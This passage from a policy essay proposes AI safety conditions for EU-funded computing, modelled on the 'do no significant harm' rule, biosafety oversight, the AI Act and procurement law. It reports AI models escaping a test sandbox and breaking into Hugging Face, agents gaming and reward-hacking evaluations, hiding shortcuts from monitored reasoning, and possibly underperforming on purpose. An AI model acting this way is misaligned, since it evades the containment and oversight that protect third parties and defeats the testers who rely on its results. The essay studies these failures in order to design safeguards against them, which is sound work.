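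The tiers don't depend on cost, so a cheap experiment with a potent toxin gets a stricter review than an expensive one with harmless bacteria. Under EuroHPC's access routes, by contrast, the level of scrutiny depends mostly on how many computing hours a project requests. For AI, an agency could ask a few questions about a project's subject and training data, and use the answers to move a small project to a higher tier.

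If an institution receives any NIH support for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, all such research there must follow the NIH guidelines, including projects funded by companies or charities. NIH can respond to a breach by suspending or ending its funding for that project or for other recombinant DNA research at the institution, or by requiring its prior approval for new projects. Universities therefore have a strong reason to make sure that their privately funded laboratories comply.

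An AI funder with a similar rule could require any company that accepted free computing time to apply the same safety tests to all its comparable models, so that the company couldn't avoid a safety condition by training the dangerous model on private machines. NIH has this power because American universities can hardly do medical research without its funding, but a well-financed AI company could refuse the free computing time. The rule would therefore mostly bind universities and small firms. It would have more influence over a gigafactory operator that was counting on hundreds of millions of euros in the second phase.

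Each institution appoints its own committee, so members often judge their colleagues' work, although at least two members must have no other connection with the institution. Since June 2025, NIH has also required institutions to publish the committees' minutes. If laboratories with sensitive work can publish this much, business secrets are a weak reason to keep DNSH or AI safety forms entirely private.

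The American rules on dangerous pathogens have harsher penalties and a much less stable history. In May 2024, the White House science office published a single policy covering work with listed pathogens and toxins that others could misuse, and work that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. The second kind needed a higher level of government review. Researchers had to identify such work themselves, their institution had to review it, and the funding agency had to approve a plan to reduce the risks. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal money for the project and for other life-science research.

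The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. The suspension was meant to last until a new policy was in place. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but they missed that deadline in early September 2025. Under the order, an institution can lose its current funding immediately and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years if it or its employees break the rules. Recipients must also accept that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, so they can be sued for fraud if they falsely certify that they comply.

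The NIH did stop funding in some cases, whereas no one can show that DNSH did so in the recovery fund. The agency told its grantees to search their own projects for dangerous research by 30 June 2025, and *Science* reported the next month that it had suspended dozens of pathogen studies. But the grantees had to work from a broad definition, with no finished policy to explain it. A careful laboratory could lose a useful tuberculosis project that a careless one would have kept by not reporting it. AI funders would have the same problem if they announced severe penalties before defining harm.

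Neither set of biological rules covers the protein laboratory's model properly. The NIH guidelines apply to real genetic material, so the laboratory would need NIH's approval to clone the gene for an extremely potent toxin, but not to train a model that could design such a toxin. The 2024 policy mentioned computer models that could directly help someone design a dangerous pathogen or toxin, but only encouraged institutions to oversee them.

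## What a "no significant harm" test for AI safety would contain

A funder that copied the DNSH rule for AI would have to decide which harms count, which projects need a full assessment, what evidence to accept and who checks it. The illustrative design below takes most of its parts from existing EU texts, but it is not an official plan.

The European Parliament's "Ethics by Design" proposal for EuroHPC and the CREATE AI Act in the US Congress tied public computing to safety more loosely. Neither used DNSH as its model, and both relied on broad principles. DNSH at least required every applicant to address the same list of harms.

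### Four harms in place of six objectives

A suitable list already exists in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts drafted the Code. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Every signatory has to assess four risks:

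- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or materials, if a model makes them easier
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks that a model makes possible
- harmful manipulation, when a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers

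According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have all signed the Code. Large developers could therefore hardly call the list unreasonable. If every funder used the list, a laboratory with both a grant and computing time would face a single definition of harm.

However, the list does not define what counts as significant. For CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, the Code covers models that "significantly" lower the barriers for attackers or increase the damage they can do, which is almost as circular as Article 17 on greenhouse gases. Signatories define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. Two developers could therefore test similar models and reach opposite conclusions, as fund managers could under the SFDR.

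A funder could fix this by defining one failing result for each harm. For weapons, a model might fail if it helps people without specialist training complete a dangerous step that a similar group can't complete with a search engine. For cyberattacks, it might fail if it breaks into a realistic, well-defended test network without human help. For loss of control, it might fail if it leaves the environment its testers confined it to or interferes with its own monitoring. Manipulation is harder to test because the effect depends on the audience and can build up over many conversations, so the funder would probably have to require a procedure instead of defining a failing result.

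A failed test need not end a project. Under the Code, a developer whose model is too risky can add safeguards and assess it again, and a funder could allow the same. But this works poorly for models that anyone can download, because users can remove many safeguards. A funder should therefore test open models without the safeguards that a determined user could remove.

The funder would also have to choose a baseline. The Code lets a developer skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older one. The new model must score no higher on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and must not create materially different dangers. This is reasonable when a company releases a cheaper version of a model it has already tested. But the older model can be one that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, as long as the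 developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. That older model may never have been thoroughly tested. A funder could accept such comparisons only with models that outside evaluators have tested for the same failing results.

### What the AI Act already requires

The AI Act's strictest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means models as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations such as an addition). The developer must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, but developers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply.

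The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, got its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models for testing, order developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also ask a developer to withdraw a model from the market. A company with €50 billion in sales could be fined up to €1.5 billion, and no funder of computing time could threaten a similar penalty.

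A funder could act sooner than the AI Office, which prefers to begin with technical discussions. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these "a first tool of choice". They are sensible with a developer who cooperates, but they take time. With the right contract, a funder could stop releasing computing hours on the day a laboratory missed its deadline for handing over test results, without having to prove that the model was dangerous. The threat of losing computing hours would matter mainly to universities and small firms.

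A funding condition could also cover models that the Act mostly does not. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) generally treats a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. A model that can do only a narrow set of tasks does not qualify, however much computing its training took. The Commission's examples include models for weather, physical systems and chess. The protein laboratory's model would probably be excluded for the same reason, although its possible misuse is a standard worry in AI safety.

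Most people who adapt an existing model are also exempt. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model that took 10²⁵ operations, using a third as much would take 25,000 chips almost four days. Training the same model to help design toxins would probably take a tiny fraction of that. The Commission set the limit high to protect ordinary innovation, which is the right choice for most adaptations. A funder has less need for such a blunt rule because it can look at each project's subject.

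### Harm before release

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally.

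The AI Act may not cover such a model. The duties to report incidents and secure a model apply only once the model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The law firm Weil also concludes, in *Are you a GPAI model provider*, that the Act generally leaves out purely internal models, unless they are essential to a product or service or affect people's rights. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to rely on this.

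Pistillo (2025), of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, calls the matter an open question in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. He reads the Act as covering a model that a company uses internally, unless the company developed and used it solely for scientific research. But he thinks that research and testing before internal use arguably fall outside the Act. So even under this fairly broad reading, the Act might not apply to a model that causes harm during its first tests.

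A funder could avoid the argument by attaching its condition to the computing time. The contract would then apply from the first hour of training, whether or not anybody released the model.

The break-in also shows that requiring tests of hacking ability can create risk. OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards for such a test, and a funder that requires these tests would be asking more laboratories to take the same risk. Many of them would have less security expertise than OpenAI. The contract would therefore also need to require precautions during testing, such as a closed network, a complete record of what the model does, and someone outside the project who can stop the test.

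The power to stop matters because warnings may not be enough. The Next Web reports that OpenAI staff noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the internet, and that after another alert on 27 June they decided the evaluation could continue. Staff who handle many alerts can't treat each one as an emergency, so a contract could require an automatic halt whenever a model connects to anything outside its test environment.

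A funder could copy the Code's reporting deadlines. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that their model was involved, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two. These deadlines do not cover near misses, which a funder would also want reported. If a model reaches the internet during a test and does nothing there, its next test may go worse.

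### Which projects need the full test

The funder should use facts it can check to decide which projects take the full test. The easiest to check is the amount of computing a customer books.

The European Commission's guidelines contain a formula for estimating the computing that went into a model:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, and L is the number of seconds they run. H is the number of operations a chip can do per second at its theoretical peak, and U is the average share of that peak it achieves. An H100's peak is roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose a customer uses all 25,000 H100-equivalents of the smallest gigafactory at 40% of their peak. The chips would do 25,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 10¹⁹, operations a second and reach 10²⁵ operations in a million seconds, which is about 11.6 days.

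| H100-equivalents | Example | Time to 10²³ operations | Time to 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | A start-up | 58 days | 16 years |
| 4,250 | 17% of the smallest site, roughly the EU's maximum share | 16 hours | 68 days |
| 25,000 | A moderate site in phase one | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |
| 75,000 | A moderate site in phase two | 56 minutes | 3.9 days |
| 100,000 | A large site in phase two | 42 minutes | 2.9 days |

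Even at the smallest gigafactory, a single customer using the whole site could cross the Act's threshold more than 30 times a year. A yearly audit report would be far too slow to catch this.

The threshold is out of date. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems and reduced paperwork for smaller firms. The summary in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists no change to the threshold, so it still appears to be 10²⁵.

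The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had assumed that its duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. The Commission can raise the threshold without a new law, and may well do so. A funder should therefore write its own threshold into the contract. If the contract simply referred to the Act, the safety condition would cover fewer projects each time the Commission raised the threshold to reduce developers' paperwork.

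The formula also leaves room for evasion. Developers choose how to estimate their computing, and the European Commission accepts estimates that, in the developer's best judgement, are accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations may have used 10.4 × 10²⁴, which is over the threshold. Developers also don't have to count failed experiments or the training of a larger model whose abilities they transfer to a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A company could train the large model privately, use public hours only for the small one, and leave most of the computing out of its estimate.

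A funder could avoid the first problem by counting booked hours instead of operations. Even at full speed, a project needs about 2.8 million H100-equivalent hours to reach 10²⁵ operations. If every project that booked more hours than this took the full test, no developer could avoid it by claiming that its chips were often idle. Distillation would need a separate question about which other models the applicant will use.

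To catch small but dangerous projects, the funder could also require the full test for any project that involves hacking, dangerous pathogens or toxins, or the removal of a model's safeguards. Other applicants would answer a few short questions.

### What counts as evidence

The Taxonomy's technical screening criteria use numerical limits, compliance with existing law, required procedures and outright exclusions. Each type has an AI equivalent, but the types that are easiest to check tend to provide the least information about a model.

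A funder could exclude any project that aims to build a model for designing weapons, or that plans to publish a model before testing it, but could not exclude a model that turns out to be dangerous by accident.

Compliance with the AI Act is also fairly easy to check, but the Act leaves out many models a funder would want to cover. Even signing the Code does not prove that a developer obeys the Act.

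The EU has the most material on procedures. For example, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for deciding who in a company is responsible for risk. Under the Code, a large developer can partly meet the requirement to allocate this responsibility by having risk monitored by a senior executive who doesn't also run research or products. An auditor can confirm this from an organisation chart. The rule is good because the person who wants to release a model shouldn't be the only one to judge it, but a company can follow it and still train a dangerous model.

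Numerical tests come closest to measuring the danger itself. The most direct kind compares people who have a model's help with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports such a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is reassuring about those models, but developers had released newer ones by the time the results came out. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's lower risk threshold, which concerns known chemical or biological weapons (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*).

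In November, Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed with the verdict but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. His doubt is a serious problem for any funding rule that passes a project when there is no evidence of significant harm, as the standard the General Court accepted for nuclear power does.

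#### Models that game their tests

Tests of behaviour are probably less reliable than tests of skill, because a model that recognises a test could behave well only during it. The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes a model's ability to tell when it is being evaluated. Signatories also have to guard against models that deliberately score low.

Recent findings suggest that models exploit their tests. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), the evaluation group METR concluded that the agents' actions in the July break-in seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. In one case, The Next Web reports, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead copied the answer from the original and was rewarded.

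Google accidentally made its evidence worse during a training run, according to its *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). It had applied a penalty to the model's written reasoning to discourage shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An official who relied on the written reasoning would have thought the model had improved.

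Testing agents one at a time may also miss how they behave in a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid reports that among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after a teammate got away with it.

A funder can deal with some of this by treating good and bad results differently. A model breaking out of its test environment is strong evidence of a problem, but a model staying inside shows only that it did so in this test. A bad result should therefore stop the computing hours, while a good result should release only the next instalment.

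Reviewers also need to see the raw results. Under the Code, a developer gives the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. If a model cheats in 10% of its runs, five random samples will contain no cheating 59% of the time. With 60 samples, the chance of missing it falls to about 0.2%, assuming the reviewer recognises cheating when it appears.

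### Who could check the answers

The AI Office would be the obvious reviewer, but it has little spare capacity. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had supported expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people. Reviewing hundreds of publicly funded projects as well would probably overwhelm the office.

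American companies have begun to give outside assessors access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had received access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

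These arrangements go well beyond what any RRF auditor had, but the company still decides what the assessors may look at. After the July break-in, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). There was some reason for this choice, since many key events happened that week, but it left out the warnings of late May and June, which a funder would most want an outsider to examine.

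The White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed in September 2026, should produce more auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire them by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). That is at least a month before minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027. An auditor of internal controls may also never test a model.

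A European funder could borrow the access terms but choose and pay the assessors itself, and decide what they examine. The Code already requires outside evaluators to be financially independent of the developer, which would be easier to achieve if the funder paid them. A contract could also repeat, almost word for word, the Code's detailed rules on what evaluators receive. The rules cover, among other things, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its written reasoning where appropriate, and enough time (at least 20 working days for most risks).

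There may not be enough qualified outside evaluators. METR appears in both the Anthropic and the OpenAI arrangements, which suggests that the field is small. The European Commission acknowledged in its 2025 guidelines that outside evaluation was still developing and that evaluators' methods might be inconsistent. Under the Code, a developer that searches early and finds no qualified evaluator can go ahead without one, as long as it takes the extra uncertainty into account. A funder should probably not copy this exception. It could instead keep its own list of evaluators and book them before it awards computing hours.

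### An example of a completed form

Suppose a start-up wants to train a model that finds and repairs flaws in software, and plans to let anyone download it. The start-up asks for 2,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, or 4.8 million hours. At 40% of peak performance, the training would take 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. But the project exceeds the funder's limit of 2.8 million hours and involves hacking, so it has to take the full test.

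The start-up doesn't have to begin with a blank page. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* is a free example that covers the same four risks, written for a hypothetical developer. This will help small firms, but it also gives them something to copy without thinking, like the sentence about insignificant impacts that ministries could copy into the RRF form. The completed form might look like this:

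| Question | What the start-up writes | How it could game the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations, with chips at 40% of peak. | At 60%, the total would pass 10²⁵. The start-up could also continue training on private machines. |
| Data and other models | Public code and reports of software flaws. No other models. | It could leave out data that it bought or generated with a stronger model. |
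| CBRN weapons | Low risk. The model scores no higher on a biology test than an existing open model. | It could choose an easy test, or run the test before the model has finished learning. |
| Loss of control | The model will work in a closed network. Staff will stop the test if it connects to anything outside. | Staff could dismiss a connection as a technical fault. |
| Cyberattacks | High risk. Outside evaluators will test the model without safeguards on a defended network. | It could hand over an early or weakened copy, or the model itself could hold back. |
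| Manipulation | Low risk. The model writes code and doesn't talk to the public. | After release, anyone could adapt it for conversation. |
| Release | Anyone can download the model after it passes the last test. | It could keep training after the test and publish a more capable version. |

The funder can check some of these answers without trusting the start-up. The operator's records will show how many chips ran and for how long. The evaluators can take a digital fingerprint of the file they test, so anyone can later see whether the published model is the same one. They can also copy the model directly from the supercomputer, which makes it much harder for the start-up to hand over a weakened version.

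The answers about weapons and manipulation are the easiest to get wrong, because the start-up has marked both risks as low. It probably believes this, since its staff know software but not toxins. The funder could run its own short biology test on every model that takes the full test. For manipulation, the funder could at least ask the start-up what someone might do with the model after adapting it, though nobody could verify the answer.

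If the funder releases the hours in four instalments, each will keep 2,000 chips busy for 25 days, but a full outside evaluation takes at least 20 working days, or about 28 days. The evaluators could take a copy of the model at the halfway point, on day 50, and report on day 78 at the earliest. The third instalment would run out on day 75, so training would have to pause for at least three days, but the funder could still withhold the last 1.2 million hours. Quick automated tests could cover the other instalments.

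A second evaluation would have to come after training, because the model may gain its most dangerous skills late. By then there would be no computing hours left to withhold, so the contract would need another penalty for publishing the model too early, such as repaying the value of the hours and a ban from future calls. If an hour is worth €2, the start-up would owe €9.6 million. That could bankrupt it, but it wouldn't remove the copies that thousands of people had already downloaded.

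This project may well fail the cyberattack test even if everyone is honest. A model has to find a software flaw before it can repair it, and a model that is good at finding flaws will often be good at exploiting them. The funder should decide in advance what to do if the project fails. Refusing it would lose a useful tool for defending hospitals and power stations. If the call for projects allowed it, a better rule would let the start-up finish the model and offer it to vetted users through its own servers, but forbid it to publish the model file.

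## Whether such conditions are lawful and what they would cost

The start-up's form is useful only if a funder can legally require it and the start-up doesn't rent private chips instead. EU bodies, including EuroHPC, spend money under the Financial Regulation, the general rulebook for the EU budget, which gives them a fair amount of freedom to attach safety conditions to grants and free computing hours. They have much less freedom to control what a gigafactory's private customers do.

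### What the Financial Regulation already allows

Since 2024, Article 33 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2024/2509* (2024) has required programmes and activities to avoid significant harm to the Taxonomy's six environmental objectives "where feasible and appropriate". This DNSH requirement covers the whole EU budget, unlike the RRF's version, but the qualifier makes it weaker. Under the RRF, a government with a harmful measure usually had to redesign or drop it.

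The "do no significant harm" rule in Article 33 covers only the environment, so officials can't use it to refuse funding for a dangerous AI model. Legislators could add AI safety to the article, which already has similar clauses on working conditions and gender equality. But those clauses, like the environmental one, apply only where feasible, and an AI clause would probably get the same qualifier. A ministry in a hurry could easily decide that testing a model for hacking skills is not feasible.

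Article 136 is more promising because it already allows conditions that protect "security or public order". The Commission must first state in the financing decision that a call affects security. Officials can then set conditions on who may take part and on the funded work, and these can apply for the whole life of a contract or grant. The article's examples mostly concern foreign influence, such as who controls a bidder and where its equipment comes from. Officials can also add security requirements based on a risk assessment of the equipment, the supplier or the recipient.

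Whether "security" covers AI safety depends on the harm. Of the four harms in the Code of Practice, weapons are the easiest case, since few would deny that helping people make a nerve agent threatens public security. Cyberattacks are nearly as easy, because the article mentions the integrity of digital infrastructure. Loss of control is arguable. A model that breaks into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's models did in July, clearly threatens digital infrastructure, but a model that resists correction inside a laboratory may not. Manipulation is the weakest case, though large-scale interference in an election could count as a threat to public order.

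An opponent could answer that legislators had foreign suppliers in mind, not a French start-up's software model. The wording mostly weighs against this reading, because the article introduces its examples with "in particular" and allows conditions on the activity itself, but a court might still accept it.

The limits in Article 136 probably matter more in practice. Conditions must be strictly necessary for security, must not unduly restrict competition and must respect the EU's trade commitments. A funder could justify a toxin test for a laboratory that designs proteins, but not for a company that makes a translation tool. Sorting projects by subject and size would therefore save work and help the funder defend its conditions in court.

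Funders would not need many new penalties. Rules adopted by the European Parliament and Council already let an official suspend payments or delivery while checking a suspected breach. If the official confirms the breach, they can end the contract or grant, or reduce the funding in proportion to how serious the breach was. A recipient that seriously neglects its main obligations can also lose access to other EU funding, after a special EU panel makes a recommendation. For a university that depends on EU grants, losing that access would be much worse than losing some computing hours.

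However, the official has to give the recipient a chance to respond before taking any measure against its rights. A funder that wants the computing hours to stop on the day a test report is late should therefore make the report a condition for releasing each instalment, because withholding the hours would then arguably not be a penalty.

### What a buyer of computing time may ask for

EuroHPC is a buyer in the gigafactory tender, so it faces tighter restrictions than it would if it were giving grants. Under the procurement rules, a buyer that weighs quality against price can use only quality criteria that are "linked to the subject matter of the contract". This stops officials from using public contracts to reward companies for things unrelated to what is being bought. The Court of Justice interpreted this requirement in cases about buses, electricity and coffee.

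*Concordia Bus* (2002) concerned a bus contract for which Helsinki gave bidders extra points if their buses were quiet and emitted little nitrogen oxide. A losing company complained, partly because the city's own bus company was one of very few with suitable gas-powered buses. The court accepted the criteria because they concerned the buses that would run on the route, and because a buyer may value clean air even if it saves no money. But the buyer had to announce its criteria in advance, avoid discrimination and not leave itself unlimited freedom of choice.

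*Wienstrom* (2003) is the most difficult case for AI safety conditions. Austrian authorities were buying electricity and gave renewable energy a weight of 45%. The court accepted the weight, but the authorities had counted only the renewable electricity a bidder could supply beyond the authorities' own expected use. That electricity would go to other customers, so the criterion had no link to the contract. The authorities also had no proper way to check the bidders' figures, and the court held that an unverifiable criterion breaches equal treatment.

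In *Max Havelaar* (2012), a Dutch province wanted organic and fair-trade coffee for its vending machines. The court ruled that the province could consider fair trade, even though it does not change the coffee itself, because it concerns how the coffee was produced and traded. But the province could not insist on particular private labels instead of listing the standards behind them, or demand in general terms that its suppliers be socially responsible.

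These cases leave plenty of room for safety conditions on the computing hours that the public buys. EuroHPC could require tests of the models trained in those hours if it described the tests in advance and had someone check the results. It could not make a signature on the Code of Practice the only accepted proof of safety, because the Code would then work much like the coffee labels. It would have to list the underlying tests and accept other evidence that a model had passed them.

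The public will buy up to about a third of a site's computing time. A condition on the models that a bank or a cloud company trains in the remaining time would apply to something the public is not buying, which seems similar to the surplus electricity in *Wienstrom*. A losing bidder could make a good case against such a condition.

EuroHPC's best reply is that public and private users share the same machine. If a private customer's model breaks out of its test environment, hospital data in the public part is at risk too. A duty to isolate dangerous tests and halt runaway programs therefore protects the publicly funded service, even when the danger starts in the private part.

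EuroHPC could also point to its description of the purchase. It calls a gigafactory "a trusted environment for innovation governed by European values and law", which suggests that it wants more than computing hours. But in the same document it says that the public will acquire access time, and the assurances it asks for in this context concern where the data are and who can interfere with the site.

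Neither argument easily covers a customer whose model stays safely inside its own part of the machine and later helps someone elsewhere make a toxin, because that harm has no real connection to the public's computing hours. Legislation is the safer route for this case. If the Council wrote the duty into the regulation that governs gigafactories, it would be a rule of the whole scheme, like the approval operators already need for some foreign customers, rather than one buyer's preference.

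Grants and free computing hours do not raise this problem, because the funder is not buying anything from the recipient. Funders still have to treat applicants equally and keep their demands proportionate, but they can set conditions on how a laboratory uses its results, as EuroHPC did with its ban on military use.

### Why the second phase is the likely opening

EuroHPC could in theory still add a safety condition to the first gigafactory contracts. Until the deadline for bids, a buyer may issue additional information if it finds an error or omission in its documents, but adding a new test would probably exceed that power. EuroHPC could also cancel the tender before signing without compensating bidders, but it would have to justify this, and governments have already waited through several delays. It cannot negotiate the condition with bidders, because it chose an open procedure, in which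 companies bid on the published terms.

After a contract is signed, Article 175 of the Financial Regulation limits how the two sides can change it. The rule protects companies that lost the tender, or never entered it, because of the original terms. EuroHPC cannot add a condition so significant that other companies might have bid or won if it had been there from the start. It also cannot significantly extend the contract's scope or shift the economic balance in the contractor's favour. A change can therefore be unlawful even if the operator agrees to it.

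Suppose a consortium wins a site by one point after barely passing on security, while its closest rival had an excellent safety team. A year later, EuroHPC adds a duty to test every large training run. The rival can fairly say that it would have won if the original call had included that duty.

An exception covers circumstances that a diligent buyer could not have foreseen, but EuroHPC would struggle to use it. It published its specifications in July 2026, the month in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so it would have difficulty arguing that dangerous models were unforeseeable. A small change is more realistic, because buyers can make changes that cost little and leave the minimum requirements alone. EuroHPC could probably add a question about biology and hacking to the screening that operators already have to do.

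The second phase is different because legislators still have to pass the law that sets up EuroHPC's successor, and they can write a safety condition into it before anyone signs a phase-two contract. A consortium would find it hard to claim a right to money that the EU has not yet budgeted.

But phase two may consist of specific contracts under the framework contracts that the winners sign in 2027, and Article 175 covers those too. If EuroHPC's successor tried to add the condition without help from legislators, it could face the same complaint from losing bidders. It would also need the agreement of the national authorities taking part in the purchase, because EuroHPC signs and amends the contracts on their behalf.

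EuroHPC could avoid most of this trouble by stating in the first contracts that operators must follow safety tests that a public body will publish and update. Applying that term later would not change the contract. The University of Bristol's terms for Isambard-AI are similar, requiring users to follow government guidance whenever it appears. The clause would have to specify which harms the tests cover and how much they could cost, because an unlimited promise to obey future rules would deter lenders and might be too vague for a court to enforce.

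### The dispute over DNSH in the next budget

The legislators who would have to add an AI condition are still arguing about how much of the environmental condition to keep. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would replace the current DNSH methods with a single set of guidance for the 2028 to 2034 budget. The guidance would distinguish activities that always comply from those the EU cannot fund, and would have to take account of each programme's objectives, existing environmental law and the paperwork for applicants. The proposal also contains the exemptions for defence, crises and overriding public interest.

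The list of 18 activities in the concept paper of July 2026 is the European Commission's first attempt at this guidance. Governments would normally have to justify an exemption when they submit their spending plans, but not when they amend a plan because of a crisis. The Commission would count an imminent danger of armed conflict as a crisis.

The Commission would also keep the power to waive DNSH in other "duly justified cases", notably where the rule would impede the EU's policy priorities. This is the most worrying of the exemptions, because one can argue that almost any harmful project serves a policy goal, so the waiver could make the rule ineffective.

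The security exemption would be even more awkward for AI, because security is a reason to add conditions under Article 136 but a reason to remove them under the DNSH proposal. A model that finds flaws in power station software could qualify for both the added conditions and the exemption.

Campaigners mostly like the idea of a single rule. CAN Europe calls unified guidance long overdue, and ClientEarth's *Guidance on applying the ‘do no significant harm’ principle* (2026) describes the proposed regulation as a positive step. They and other groups disagree with many governments about the exemptions. *How much “significant harm” can a €2 trillion EU budget do?* (Giufrè, 2026), an article credited to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, calls them "colossal loopholes". It traces them partly to lobbying by large companies and the oil and gas industry.

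Governments agreed their position on the regulation on 26 June 2026. According to a statement by the environmental group WWF in EUbusiness' *Council backs boost for nature and climate in EU budget spending* (2026), they kept DNSH but added exemptions for areas such as migration and border management, and dropped the requirement to define clearly which activities the EU cannot fund. The Commission evidently still wants a list of such activities, since it published one less than three weeks later.

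*Italy leads push to weaken green rules in €2 trillion EU budget* (Sorgi and Gros, 2026) reports that the Italian government is trying to derail the "do no significant harm" rule, which business lobbies and the centre-right European People's Party also dislike. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni told the Italian parliament that the United States and China are spending billions on their industries and that Europe must not "become an obstacle to its own industry and competitiveness". She was talking about green rules, but a government that wants to attract a gigafactory could make the same argument against safety tests.

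The European Parliament expects to adopt its position at the end of 2026 at the earliest, and will then negotiate with the Council. The budget is also unsettled. The Parliament rejected the governments' first draft in June (Euronews' *EU Parliament rejects member states’ first draft of long-term budget* (2026)). The Parliament and the Council have both contested the Commission's plan to merge the funds for regions and farming, according to IDDRI's *The EU's multiannual financial framework for 2028-2034* (2026). On 25 November, António Costa, who chairs the summits of EU leaders, proposed a compromise in the European Council's *A realistic proposal for the EU's next long-term budget* (2026).

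An agreement before the end of 2026 would let the EU adopt the necessary laws in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Streamlined EU budget faces scrutiny as reforms collide with regional needs*. If the talks take longer, the gigafactories' phase-two money will probably arrive later. Legislators would then have more time to write a safety condition, but they would also face more pressure to release the money without one.

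### What paperwork and repayment clauses have cost

The evidence on the cost of DNSH is mostly qualitative. In its 2025 proposal, the European Commission cites evaluations of programmes such as the RRF and InvestEU, which found that DNSH created paperwork, made funding harder to get and left applicants unsure what would pass. The Commission thinks this may have hurt competitiveness in important sectors, but it gives no figure for the cost or for the number of applicants who gave up. The European Court of Auditors found that uncertainty about DNSH was a common cause of delay under the RRF.

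These complaints are about vagueness at least as much as strictness. A company can budget for a demanding test if it knows what the test is, but not for a rule that two officials read differently. This is another reason to define what counts as a failing result for AI before the call opens.

Research grants may be the worst case, because researchers do some of the work DNSH requires with little benefit to the environment. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission launches survey on ‘do no significant harm’ principle under 2028-2034 MFF* (2026) notes that DNSH is built into Horizon Europe's proposal template, but evaluators usually do not score it.

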